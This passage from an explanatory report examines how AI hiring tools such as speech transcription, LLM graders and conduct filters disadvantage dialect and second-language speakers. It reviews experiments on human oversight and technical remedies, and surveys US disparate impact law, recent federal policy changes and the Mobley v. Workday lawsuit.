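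Those systems date from 2019, and speech recognition has improved a great deal since, but more recent figures still show a gap for second-language speakers. Natalie Sheard's *Algorithm-Facilitated Discrimination* (2025), a study of AI hiring in Australia, reports one vendor's own error rates, which were under 10% for native speakers in the United States and between 12% and 22% for non-native speakers, with the highest rate for people from China.

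A transcription error doesn't always lower an applicant's score. An LLM can often infer what a garbled word should have been, and a missing "um" may help. But losing the name of a programming language or the word "not" could change the meaning of an answer. No vendor has published how much its transcription errors change applicants' scores.

In March 2025, the ACLU and its partners filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The facts are in dispute. The complainant, a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit, applied for a promotion in 2024. She alleges that Intuit made her take an automated HireVue video interview, refused her request for human captioning, and rejected her with advice to practise active listening. The complaint also alleges that such systems are likely to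 perform worse for deaf speakers and for people who speak Indigenous varieties of English.

Intuit and HireVue both called the complaint meritless. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue said Intuit hadn't used an AI-based assessment in the interview. If HireVue is right, the software didn't score the applicant's speech, and the case is about captions and a human decision. The complaint therefore isn't evidence that an automated score was wrong.

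### A field experiment with an AI interviewer

The best experimental evidence from live hiring is in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). They worked with a recruitment company filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. About 70,000 applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

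Applicants interviewed by the AI received job offers 9.7% of the time, compared with 8.7% for those interviewed by people, a relative increase of 12%. They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. The extra offers therefore don't seem to have gone to people unsuited to the work.

The results on language ability are more ambiguous. Among applicants who had a choice, 78% chose to be interviewed by the AI, and those with lower test scores were more likely to choose it. People with weaker English may have expected the AI to be more patient or less judgemental, but the test also measured analytical skills, so language may not be the reason. Recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher but relied more on the test when deciding whom to hire. If the test penalises imperfect English more than the job requires, relying on it more could hurt some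 of the applicants who preferred the AI.

English is a second language for most people in the Philippines, so the experiment is good evidence that an AI interviewer doesn't have to reduce second-language speakers' chances overall. But it compared interviewers rather than applicants with different accents, and the AI didn't score or reject anyone. *Applied and Filtered*, a 2026 audit of a public employment agency, distinguishes how a hiring tool behaves from what the wider hiring process produces, and Jabarian and Henkel measured the latter. A model that rejected applicants by itself could produce quite different results from the same interviews.

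### Whether an audit could find a threefold gap

None of these records contains false positive rates by dialect or first language. Sample-size calculations don't support the explanation that differences in these rates are too small to detect without enormous samples.

Take the conduct filter from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts from one group and 6% from another. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's "power") and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none. The number of harmless texts needed from each group is approximately

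*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false positive rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. This gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 370

In samples of that size, the auditor would expect about 7 wrong flags in the first group and 22 in the second. Labelling all 740 texts at a minute each would take a little over 12 hours, but the labels would be reliable only if the labeller knew the dialect.

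Detecting a smaller gap, such as false positive rates of 2% and 3%, takes far more data, about 3,800 texts per group. The texts should also come from different people, because 370 posts by ten applicants mostly show how the filter treats those ten.

A large employer or vendor could easily collect 370 texts per group, but a single job opening often wouldn't attract enough applicants. The pymetrics records contain about 155,000 applications from people who identified themselves as Black, spread over roughly 1,700 positions, or about 90 per position. Even with unlimited texts from one group, the auditor would need about 280 from the other. Pooling texts across positions would solve this, and it is less risky for a conduct filter than for a suitability score, as long as the same classifier and threshold apply to every job.

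A typical Local Law 144 audit would still miss the gap, however many applicants it covered. It doesn't record who writes in a dialect or learned English later in life, and it doesn't label any text as harmless. Even if the two groups were racial categories and every applicant's text was harmless, the auditor would calculate the impact ratio of 0.96 from the earlier example. DCWP doesn't require a significance test that might draw attention to the difference, so the employer could publish that ratio and keep using the filter.

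## Trials of human review and other remedies

When an employer finds a gap in its false positive rates, the most common proposal for closing it is to let the software recommend and have a person decide. This helps only if the person overrules the software when it is wrong and judges applicants more fairly than the software does.

### Choosing candidates with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far people follow a biased model. They recruited US adults online and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth had experience in a different occupation. Anyone who left out the fifth candidate had to choose two people from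 one group and one from the other.

Participants first chose without advice, then made three more choices with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased recommendations either favored White candidates at the rate measured in real embedding models or reversed that preference. The severely biased ones included candidates from only one group. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

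| Advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People departed from the advice only slightly, and only when it was extreme. A low opinion of the advice didn't reliably protect them. Participants who called it unimportant moved by 4 percentage points when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them.

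Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing. It measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Those who took it first made choices about 13% less stereotypical. A University of Washington (2025) summary suggests that adding such tests to hiring training may reduce bias. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The 13% figure also pools choices made with every kind of advice and with none, so it doesn't show that the test made anyone more willing to overrule a model.

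The four main candidates were equally good, so participants didn't have to choose a worse candidate to follow the advice. The experiment shows that a model's advice can almost completely determine which of several equally good candidates people choose, but not that people would reject a clearly better candidate because of it.

Professionals followed advice much less in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 1,411 HR and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had done a task earlier, and the HR staff earned more if the person they hired had added up more numbers correctly. One AI model used gender and nationality in its recommendations, which favoured men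 and Germans, while a "fair" model used neither.

Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the advice. They followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They had favoured women without AI, but they favoured men with the discriminatory model. With the fair model, the gender gap disappeared but their preferences about nationality remained. Participants' scepticism didn't improve their decisions, since most would have earned more by following either model every time.

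The most encouraging evidence comes from live recruiting. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal whose recruiters search a CV database and contact suitable people. A model suggests 100 candidates for each vacancy, which recruiters can use or ignore. The researchers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, much like an impact ratio.

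| Who selected the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| The model's top suggestions alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, then searched | 0.85 |
| – from the model's list only | 0.79 |
| – from their own search afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to how hard the vacancy looked, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect differences between the vacancies. The comparison with the model alone is more convincing. These recruiters could also consider applicants who weren't on the list, whereas a reviewer who sees only the applicants a model has passed can't reconsider anyone it rejected.

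### How recruiters react to accents, dialects and spelling

All three studies concerned race, gender or nationality. A reviewer who checks a low score for an answer in dialect may also be biased against the dialect. Screening software replaces or assists people who already have this bias, so it should be compared with them, not with a perfect judge.

*A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments with 7,596 participants. Interviewees with standard accents got better evaluations (*d* = 0.46). If ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen interviewee with a standard accent would outscore one with a non-standard accent about 63% of the time. Stereotypes of competence strongly predicted the gap. It didn't depend significantly on how easy the accent was to understand or how much speaking the job required, which makes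 it hard to defend as a judgement about communication.

An earlier review of 27 papers, described by the University of Queensland (2022), found the strongest bias against accents of minority groups. Maindidze and colleagues found no significant difference by type of accent, so it is unsettled whether the type matters. Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* reports no evidence that HR professionals were less biased than other people, or that interviewers who spoke a non-standard variety were more lenient.

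Recruiters also punish spelling errors. Sterkens, Caers and colleagues (2023), in *Costly mistakes*, had 445 recruiters in Flanders judge fictitious graduates' résumés for manual and office jobs. Two spelling errors lowered the probability of an interview by 7.3 percentage points, and five lowered it by 18.5. About half of the penalty came from what recruiters inferred about the applicant, mainly lower mental ability. The applicants all had Flemish names and listed Dutch as their mother tongue, so the study did not test whether recruiters forgive errors by second-language writers. Recruiters may not, since in a US experiment that Sterkens and colleagues cite, non-White applicants got lower salary offers than White applicants with the same number of errors.

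None of these studies had recruiters and a language model assess the same answers, so we can't say which penalises dialect or imperfect English more. But an employer can't assume that adding a recruiter will remove the penalty.

### Telling the model to ignore style

The easiest technical remedy is to tell the model not to penalise writing style. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing, then made three altered versions of each answer with the same content. They gave two LLMs a detailed rubric and told them "Do NOT penalize for grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style", with a similar line about informal and non-standard English. The table shows how many points out of ten the altered essays still lost.

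| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Answers in maths and programming lost almost nothing. If the same holds in hiring, a question with a checkable answer ("How would you find the duplicate orders in this table?") is less risky than "Tell me about yourself".

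Jadhav and colleagues conclude that prompting fails as a remedy, but they never graded the essays without the instruction, so the original penalty might have been 2 points or 4. The experiment shows only that a large penalty can remain when the instruction is given.

Other trials did include a comparison, and their results were mixed. Similar instructions narrowed the hedging gap in some of Kharchenko and colleagues' models and widened it in others. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) tested a prompt that told models to recognise dialect. The prompt improved accuracy on questions written in AAE but slightly reduced it on SAE questions. With the prompt, GPT-4 still answered 81.7% of SAE questions correctly, compared with 74.8% of AAE questions.

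Ullasci and colleagues compared a plain instruction to judge only content with two more elaborate methods. Step-by-step reasoning, in which the model checked whether dialect had influenced its answer, reduced stereotyping in Claude Haiku 4.5. A chain of three calls, in which one model answers, another criticises the answer and a third revises it, helped all three models tested but roughly triples the number of calls per applicant. Another LLM rated how biased the answers were, and its ratings may have been skewed when an answer discussed its own bias. The study used only 15 pairs of texts, so the chain needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

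### Rewriting every answer in the same register

An employer could instead have a model rewrite all answers in plain SAE and score only the rewritten versions. Perfect rewriting would remove the gap in a matched-guise test, because both versions would become the same text. No one appears to have tried this on real applications and measured who then passed.

A model is unlikely to rewrite applications perfectly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that they tended to continue AAE text in SAE. It also reports that models routinely misinterpret the dialect, and that multiple negatives, as in "ain't nobody", triggered the strongest preference for SAE. If a model changes an applicant's "I be training the new people" to "I am training the new people", it makes a regular responsibility sound like a temporary task. The scoring model never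 sees the original, so it can't recover the lost meaning.

Rewriting only the answers that look non-standard would help or hurt those applicants for reasons unrelated to their experience. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that screening models favor some models' writing regardless of the candidate's quality, and that these preferences change as models are updated. To avoid this problem, the employer would have to rewrite everyone's answers with the same model, and score the originals separately if the job requires good written English.

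Activation steering changes the model's internal calculations as it reads, without rewriting the text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* located the layers most responsible for the preference for Standard American English (SAE) and shifted their activity along a direction associated with dialect. This improved the models' ability to continue AAE text in AAE about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included prompting and fine-tuning. It also largely preserved their fluency in SAE. However, a model that writes AAE well might still give its speakers low scores, which the abstract's results don't address. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses a closed model through a vendor can't do it.

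### Fixed rubrics and separate scores

A rubric lists what a good answer contains and how many points each element earns, which leaves less room for scoring on general impression. Freie Universität Berlin's account recommends the human equivalent, structured interviews with predefined questions about the job. Jadhav and colleagues' prompt already included a rubric, but its levels described overall quality ("partially correct with missing elements"). A rubric that gives points for naming a tool or describing a result might work better, but their study didn't compare the two.

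A rubric's language can affect scores. In exploratory checks on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with English rubrics, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish answers. Translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the Spanish answers' average score. A rubric in formal SAE might similarly favour answers that repeat its wording, although nobody has shown this for dialects of one language.

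Scoring each applicant alone costs little and avoids the larger gaps that Kondapally and colleagues often found in side-by-side comparisons. But it doesn't remove the bias, and it produces more ties that the employer must break some other way.

### Relabelling posts and moving the threshold

Of the remedies for conduct filters, having speakers of the dialect relabel the training data addresses the cause most directly, because the classifier then stops learning that friendly posts are abusive. Briefing annotators about dialect reduced biased labels in Sap and colleagues' experiment, but the experiment didn't measure how many fewer applicants a retrained filter would flag. Relabeling takes annotators' time, and some posts will remain disputed because speakers of a dialect don't always agree.

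Relabelling also corrects the audit. If outside annotators wrongly label 100 of 1,000 harmless AAE posts as toxic, and a filter flags those 100 and 20 others, its false positive rate appears to be 20 ÷ 900, or 2.2%. With correct labels, the rate is 120 ÷ 1,000, or 12%. An employer that doesn't relabel the posts could declare the filter fair and stop investigating.

Raising the threshold for everyone is easier, but it lets more abuse through, and in Ghimire's benchmark almost no threshold closed the gap. Setting a separate threshold for each group or adjusting scores could close it. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) found that an open-weight model's scores for TOEFL essays differed consistently by the writer's first language. A consistent difference is easy to correct by adding points back, but doing so introduces errors if the lower scores are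 accurate. According to the study, someone must first establish whether the difference reflects bias or real differences in proficiency.

U.S. law also limits which remedies employers can use. Section 2000e-2(l) of title 42 of the U.S. Code (1995) bars them from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban in 1991, after a dispute over ranking applicants within their own racial group. National Academies Press' *Issues in Equity and Law* describes how the Departments of Labor and Justice reached opposite conclusions about whether such adjustments were legal and fair. An employer may still change the threshold for everyone or replace the model. The ban doesn't mention dialect or first language, but an adjustment for either would closely resemble one for race or national origin.

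### Equal error rates or equally reliable flags

Even without legal limits, no threshold can make a filter fair in every sense at once. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 100 people in the first group and 20 in the second have posted real threats, giving base rates of 10% and 2%. In both groups, a filter flags 80% of the applicants who posted threats and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

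| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening applicants flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Harmless applicants flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 64% | 25% |

Although the error rates are equal, an employer who treats all flags alike will misjudge about three quarters of the people flagged in the second group and about one third in the first. For 64% of flags in the second group to be correct while the filter still catches 16 people, it could wrongly flag only 9. Its false positive rate there would be 9 ÷ 980, or 0.9%, compared with 5% in the first group.

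Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship:

false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × (1 − miss rate)

where *p* is the base rate and *v* the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have the same *v* and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Such scores can't be equally accurate as probabilities in both groups and also give equal average scores to the harmless people in each group and to the harmful people in each group. The exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction.

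These results don't make every gap unavoidable. A better model can still make fewer mistakes in both groups, and the results apply only where base rates really differ. If annotators mistake dialect for abuse, AAE speakers will appear to have a higher base rate than they do. An employer could then defend a high false positive rate as mathematically unavoidable when the labels caused it.

### Sending flags to a reader

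Since some wrong flags will remain, an employer can reduce the harm by sending flagged applicants to a human reviewer instead of rejecting them. In the earlier example of a conduct filter, 20 harmless applicants in group A and 60 in group B were flagged. If a reviewer clears 90% of them, only 2 in group A and 6 in group B are rejected. Group B's rate of wrongful rejection is still three times as high, but 54 of its applicants are back in the process. At five minutes each, the 80 reviews take less than seven hours.

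The result depends on who reads the flagged applications. If the reader doesn't know group B's dialect and clears only 70% of its wrong flags, 18 people in group B and 2 in group A are wrongly rejected. That is far fewer than before, but the ratio between the groups has grown from three to nine.

No trial has measured how many wrong flags on applicants' language a reader would clear. In Wilson and colleagues' study, participants saw the recommendation beside each résumé and mostly followed it, which suggests that the display affects readers' decisions. An employer could hide the flag and mix flagged posts with unflagged ones, so that the reader judges each post before learning whether the software flagged it. This takes more reading time but also shows how often the reader objects to posts that the software passed.

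## US discrimination law on unequal screening, accent and dialect

Employers in the United States may reject applicants for poor reasons, including a classifier's misreading of a joke, as long as no statute forbids the reason. An applicant challenging a screening model therefore has to connect its errors to a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and applies to employers with at least 15 employees. Other statutes cover age and disability. None of these statutes lists dialect, accent or first language as a protected trait.

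Disparate treatment is hard to prove when software does the screening, because the claimant must show that someone intended the harm. In the western states of the Ninth Circuit, an employer's mere awareness that a policy hurts a group doesn't prove intent. Challenges to screening models therefore rely mainly on disparate impact.

### The three stages of a disparate impact claim

The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. In the 1960 census, 34% of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well.

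In 1991, Congress added rules for disparate-impact claims to Title VII (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k)). A claim now goes through three stages, and the burden of proof shifts to the other party at each new stage.

In a disparate impact case, the claimant must first identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. If the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the statute lets the claimant challenge the whole process as one practice. This could help claimants when a model merges many signals into a single score.

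The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court left the burden of persuasion with the claimant at this stage. Congress reversed that part of the decision in 1991, so an employer that can't prove this now loses.

If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that would do less harm.

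An employer can't defend a biased filter by showing that its recruiters evened up the numbers later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for supervisor posts passed a written test at about 68% of the White rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of White ones. The Supreme Court held that those who had failed the test could still sue over it.

A claimant who wins can get a court order to change the practice, and sometimes a job or back pay, but not compensatory or punitive damages, which Congress reserved for intentional discrimination. One wrongly flagged applicant for an hourly job may therefore struggle to find a lawyer, which is one reason these claims tend to become group lawsuits.

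### A conduct filter that over-flags AAE

The conduct filter in the earlier example flags 2% of one group and 6% of the other. A claimant challenging it should identify the practice narrowly, as this classifier at this threshold. If the claimant attacks social media checks in general, the employer can defend the idea of screening for threats rather than the tool it used.

The disparity is easier to prove than the four-fifths rule suggests, because the statute sets no minimum ratio and courts treat the rule as a rough guide. In a close parallel, *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers argued that the department's hair test for drugs had wrongly detected cocaine in some of them. About 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive, compared with just under 0.3% of White ones. The ratio between their pass rates was 0.99, well above four-fifths. The First Circuit, the federal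 appeals court for most of New England, still held that the difference was statistically significant and that this was enough for the first stage of the claim. Other courts have also considered whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice, so a claimant elsewhere might have a harder time.

At this stage, the claimant doesn't have to prove that any flag was wrong. The comparison, however, has to be between races and not between dialects, which dilutes the gap. Suppose the filter flags 10% of applicants who post in AAE and 2% of everyone else. If 40% of Black applicants post in AAE and no White applicants do, the rate for Black applicants is

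0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%

The filter flags people who write in African American English (AAE) five times as often as other people, but it flags Black applicants only 2.6 times as often as White applicants. With 1,000 applicants of each race, the racial difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (*z* = 3.8). With 100 of each, it isn't statistically significant (*z* = 1.2), so someone rejected by a small employer might have no statistical case.

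At the second stage, the employer will argue that threats and harassment matter in any workplace. False positives won't necessarily defeat that argument, because a filter can make many mistakes and still help predict who has posted threats. In the earlier example with a 2% base rate of real threats, only 25% of the flags were correct, but a flagged applicant was about 12 times as likely as the average applicant to have posted a threat. The argument is weaker for a flag on profanity or a reclaimed slur, since such words are weak evidence of how someone would behave at work.

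The claimant's best chance is probably the third stage. In Hu's comparison, one model had both fewer false alarms and fewer misses than another, and an employer using the worse model would find it hard to explain a refusal to switch. Reviewing flags before rejecting anyone is another possible alternative. In its second ruling in the Boston case, in 2016, the First Circuit accepted that the department's test was job-related but let the officers pursue a similar proposal, under which those with a positive hair test would have taken a series of random urine tests.

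### Connecting dialect to race

An employer accused of disparate treatment over dialect could also argue that Title VII doesn't protect dialect because people can change it, since many speakers of African American English also use Standard American English. The employer could cite *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016), in which an insurance-claims company withdrew a job offer when a Black applicant refused to cut off her dreadlocks. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that Title VII protects traits a person can't change, and that these don't include hairstyles.

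That reasoning matters less in a disparate impact claim, because the trait an employer screens for doesn't itself have to be protected. A high school diploma isn't a racial trait, but requiring one excluded far more Black men than White men in North Carolina. In such a claim, dialect explains the racial gap, and Hofmann and colleagues' matched texts are the kind of evidence that could support that explanation.

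At least one court has accepted linguists' evidence of the connection between dialect and race. In a 1979 case brought by Black schoolchildren in Ann Arbor, Michigan, a federal judge ordered the school district to take African American English into account when teaching reading. The judge relied on a statute about equal educational opportunities, so the ruling doesn't govern hiring.

Employers can also argue that the applicant could have switched to SAE. The Ninth Circuit accepted a version of this argument in *Garcia v. Spun Steak Co.* (1993), a disparate impact case about a meat company's rule that workers speak only English on the job. The court held that the rule didn't significantly harm bilingual workers because they could readily comply. The argument has some force against an applicant who answers interview questions in AAE, but much less against one whose old posts to friends turn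 up in a social media check, because that applicant couldn't have known when writing them that a filter would be applied to them.

The worker lost in the closest employment case on dialect. James Kahakua, who worked for the National Weather Service in Honolulu and spoke with a Hawaiian Creole accent, applied for a post that involved reading forecasts on the radio. The service preferred someone with standard pronunciation. A federal judge found this preference legitimate and reasoned that Kahakua's race did not prevent him from using that pronunciation. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 1989 without a published opinion. The post involved speaking to the public, so the ruling offers little guidance on a warehouse worker whose written answers contain a habitual "be".

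### Accent and English fluency

National origin gives second-language speakers a clearer basis for a discrimination claim. The leading case is *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989). Manuel Fragante, who had emigrated from the Philippines, got the highest score of 721 people on a written civil service test and applied to be a clerk at the city's motor vehicle office. The interviewers rejected him after a short interview because they found his accent hard to understand. The job involved answering questions from the public all day, in person and by phone.

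The Ninth Circuit ruled for the city but said an employer may count an accent against someone only if it "interferes materially with job performance". Because accent and national origin are so closely connected, the court warned that employers could use communication skills as an excuse for discrimination, and it told trial judges to examine such explanations very carefully.

The University of Oklahoma demoted Donaciano Carino, a Filipino-born supervisor in a dental laboratory, partly because of his accent. In *Carino v. University of Oklahoma* (1984), the Tenth Circuit upheld a finding of discrimination because the accent didn't interfere with his work.

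Both cases concerned disparate treatment by people who had heard the worker speak. An accent can still affect the scores of an interview model that uses only transcripts, because it can cause transcription errors. A court applying the same test would ask whether the speaker's English would cause problems in the job. An employer could answer that more easily if it had scored English separately.

In its 1980 guidelines, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) defined national origin discrimination to include denying someone a job because they have the linguistic characteristics of a national origin group. It also said it would carefully investigate fluency requirements and objections to foreign accents, among other practices. In 2016 guidance, the EEOC took the view that an employer may require fluency only if the particular position needs it, and only at the level the position needs.

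These guidelines never had the force of a statute. In *Spun Steak*, the Ninth Circuit refused to follow the section that presumed English-only rules to be harmful.

If an AI-text detector wrongly flagged Chinese-born applicants more often than others, those applicants could likewise claim a disparate impact based on national origin. Second-language speakers as a whole are harder to fit under the statute, since they come from many countries. The statistics would also be hard to assemble, because US employers routinely collect applicants' race and sex but rarely their national origin.

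### The federal retreat

The federal government is now trying to narrow disparate impact law. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact by the end of the month. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds.

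In a June 9, 2026 opinion requested by the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII was unconstitutional. Its main argument was that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid such results. Its chief example was *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The office reasoned that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers to do so either.

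The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover hidden intent. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, in which the Supreme Court required circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination before a voting map can violate section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. For employment, it proposes three limits:

- Employers would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Selection procedures such as background checks and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless the claimant showed otherwise.
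- Claimants would have to show that the specific practice caused the disparity, starting with the facts in their first complaint.
- Claimants would have to prove that an alternative was equally effective, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

The opinion also criticizes the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. If a selection procedure has an adverse impact, the guidelines call for a validation study, which tests whether the procedure measures something that matters in the job. The guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. The Office of Legal Counsel considers this far more than the statute requires.

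These limits would probably defeat the claim against the conduct filter. A social media check is a background check, so a court would presume it job-related, and a filter that catches some real threats serves a valid purpose. Having a person review the flags would take staff time, and under the opinion, an employer's refusal of a more costly alternative doesn't imply bad intent. The claimant would have to rely on another model that cost no more and caught threats at least as well.

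### The critics' reply

On July 1, a group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarizes in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They contend that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*, and that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing voting districts. They also argue that disparate impact is one of the few rules that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers.

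The critics have the better argument about the statute. Congress put the burden of proving job-relatedness on employers in 1991, as the Office of Legal Counsel itself recounts, and a presumption that most selection procedures are job-related would shift much of that burden back to claimants. The constitutional question is more open. The majority in *Ricci* decided how to reconcile Title VII's disparate-treatment and disparate-impact provisions but expressly did not decide the constitutional question. In a 2015 housing case, the Court warned that liability based only on statistics would raise serious constitutional questions. A majority could therefore adopt some of the proposed limits, though it hasn't done so for Title VII.

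The Justice Department's opinion can change what federal agencies do, but it can't amend a statute or overrule *Griggs*. Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep following the established framework because private claimants can still sue and states can enforce their own laws. An applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. If the agency declines to pursue the charge, it can issue a notice that lets the applicant go to court.

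| Source of law or guidance | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Title VII, including section 2000e-2(k) | Unchanged; binds employers and courts |
| *Griggs* | Still binding on lower courts |
| Executive Order 14281 (April 23, 2025) | Directs federal agencies, not courts or private claimants |
| Justice Department opinion (June 9, 2026) | Guides the executive branch; doesn't bind courts |
| EEOC guidance on affirmative action | Rescinded June 30, 2026 |
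| Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule | Planned repeal under White House review in October 2026 |
| EEOC national origin guidelines of 1980 | Repeal planned |

White House review comes before publication, so the Uniform Guidelines remain in effect until the agencies complete the repeal. After the repeal, courts could still use significance tests, as the First Circuit did in Boston, and cite the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb. Repealing the 1980 guidelines would remove the federal text that most clearly connects language with national origin, but the decisions in *Fragante* and *Carino* would still stand.

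### Mobley v. Workday

The main test of these rules for hiring software is a lawsuit against Workday, a company whose platform many large employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, filed it in February 2023. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern whom the law covers, which claims may continue and what evidence the two sides must share.

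Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), one employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data. In ruling on the motion to dismiss, the judge had to assume that his factual claims were true.

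Workday first argued that it sells software and isn't the applicants' employer. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in her order of July 12, 2024. Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to it a task employers traditionally do, rejecting applicants or moving them forward. It made no difference that software did the work instead of a person. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

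Lin also considered a vendor that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without its customers' knowledge. If vendors couldn't be liable as agents, it appeared that nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, though Mobley may ask to restore them if evidence of intent emerges. She let the disparate impact claims proceed. Mobley only had to show that a disparity was plausible, a much lower standard than proving it, and Lin reasoned that 100 rejections across many employers, with Workday as the common factor, were enough.

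### The age collective and the 2026 rulings

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes the standard as close to plausibility. The only consequence at this stage is that potential members receive notice.

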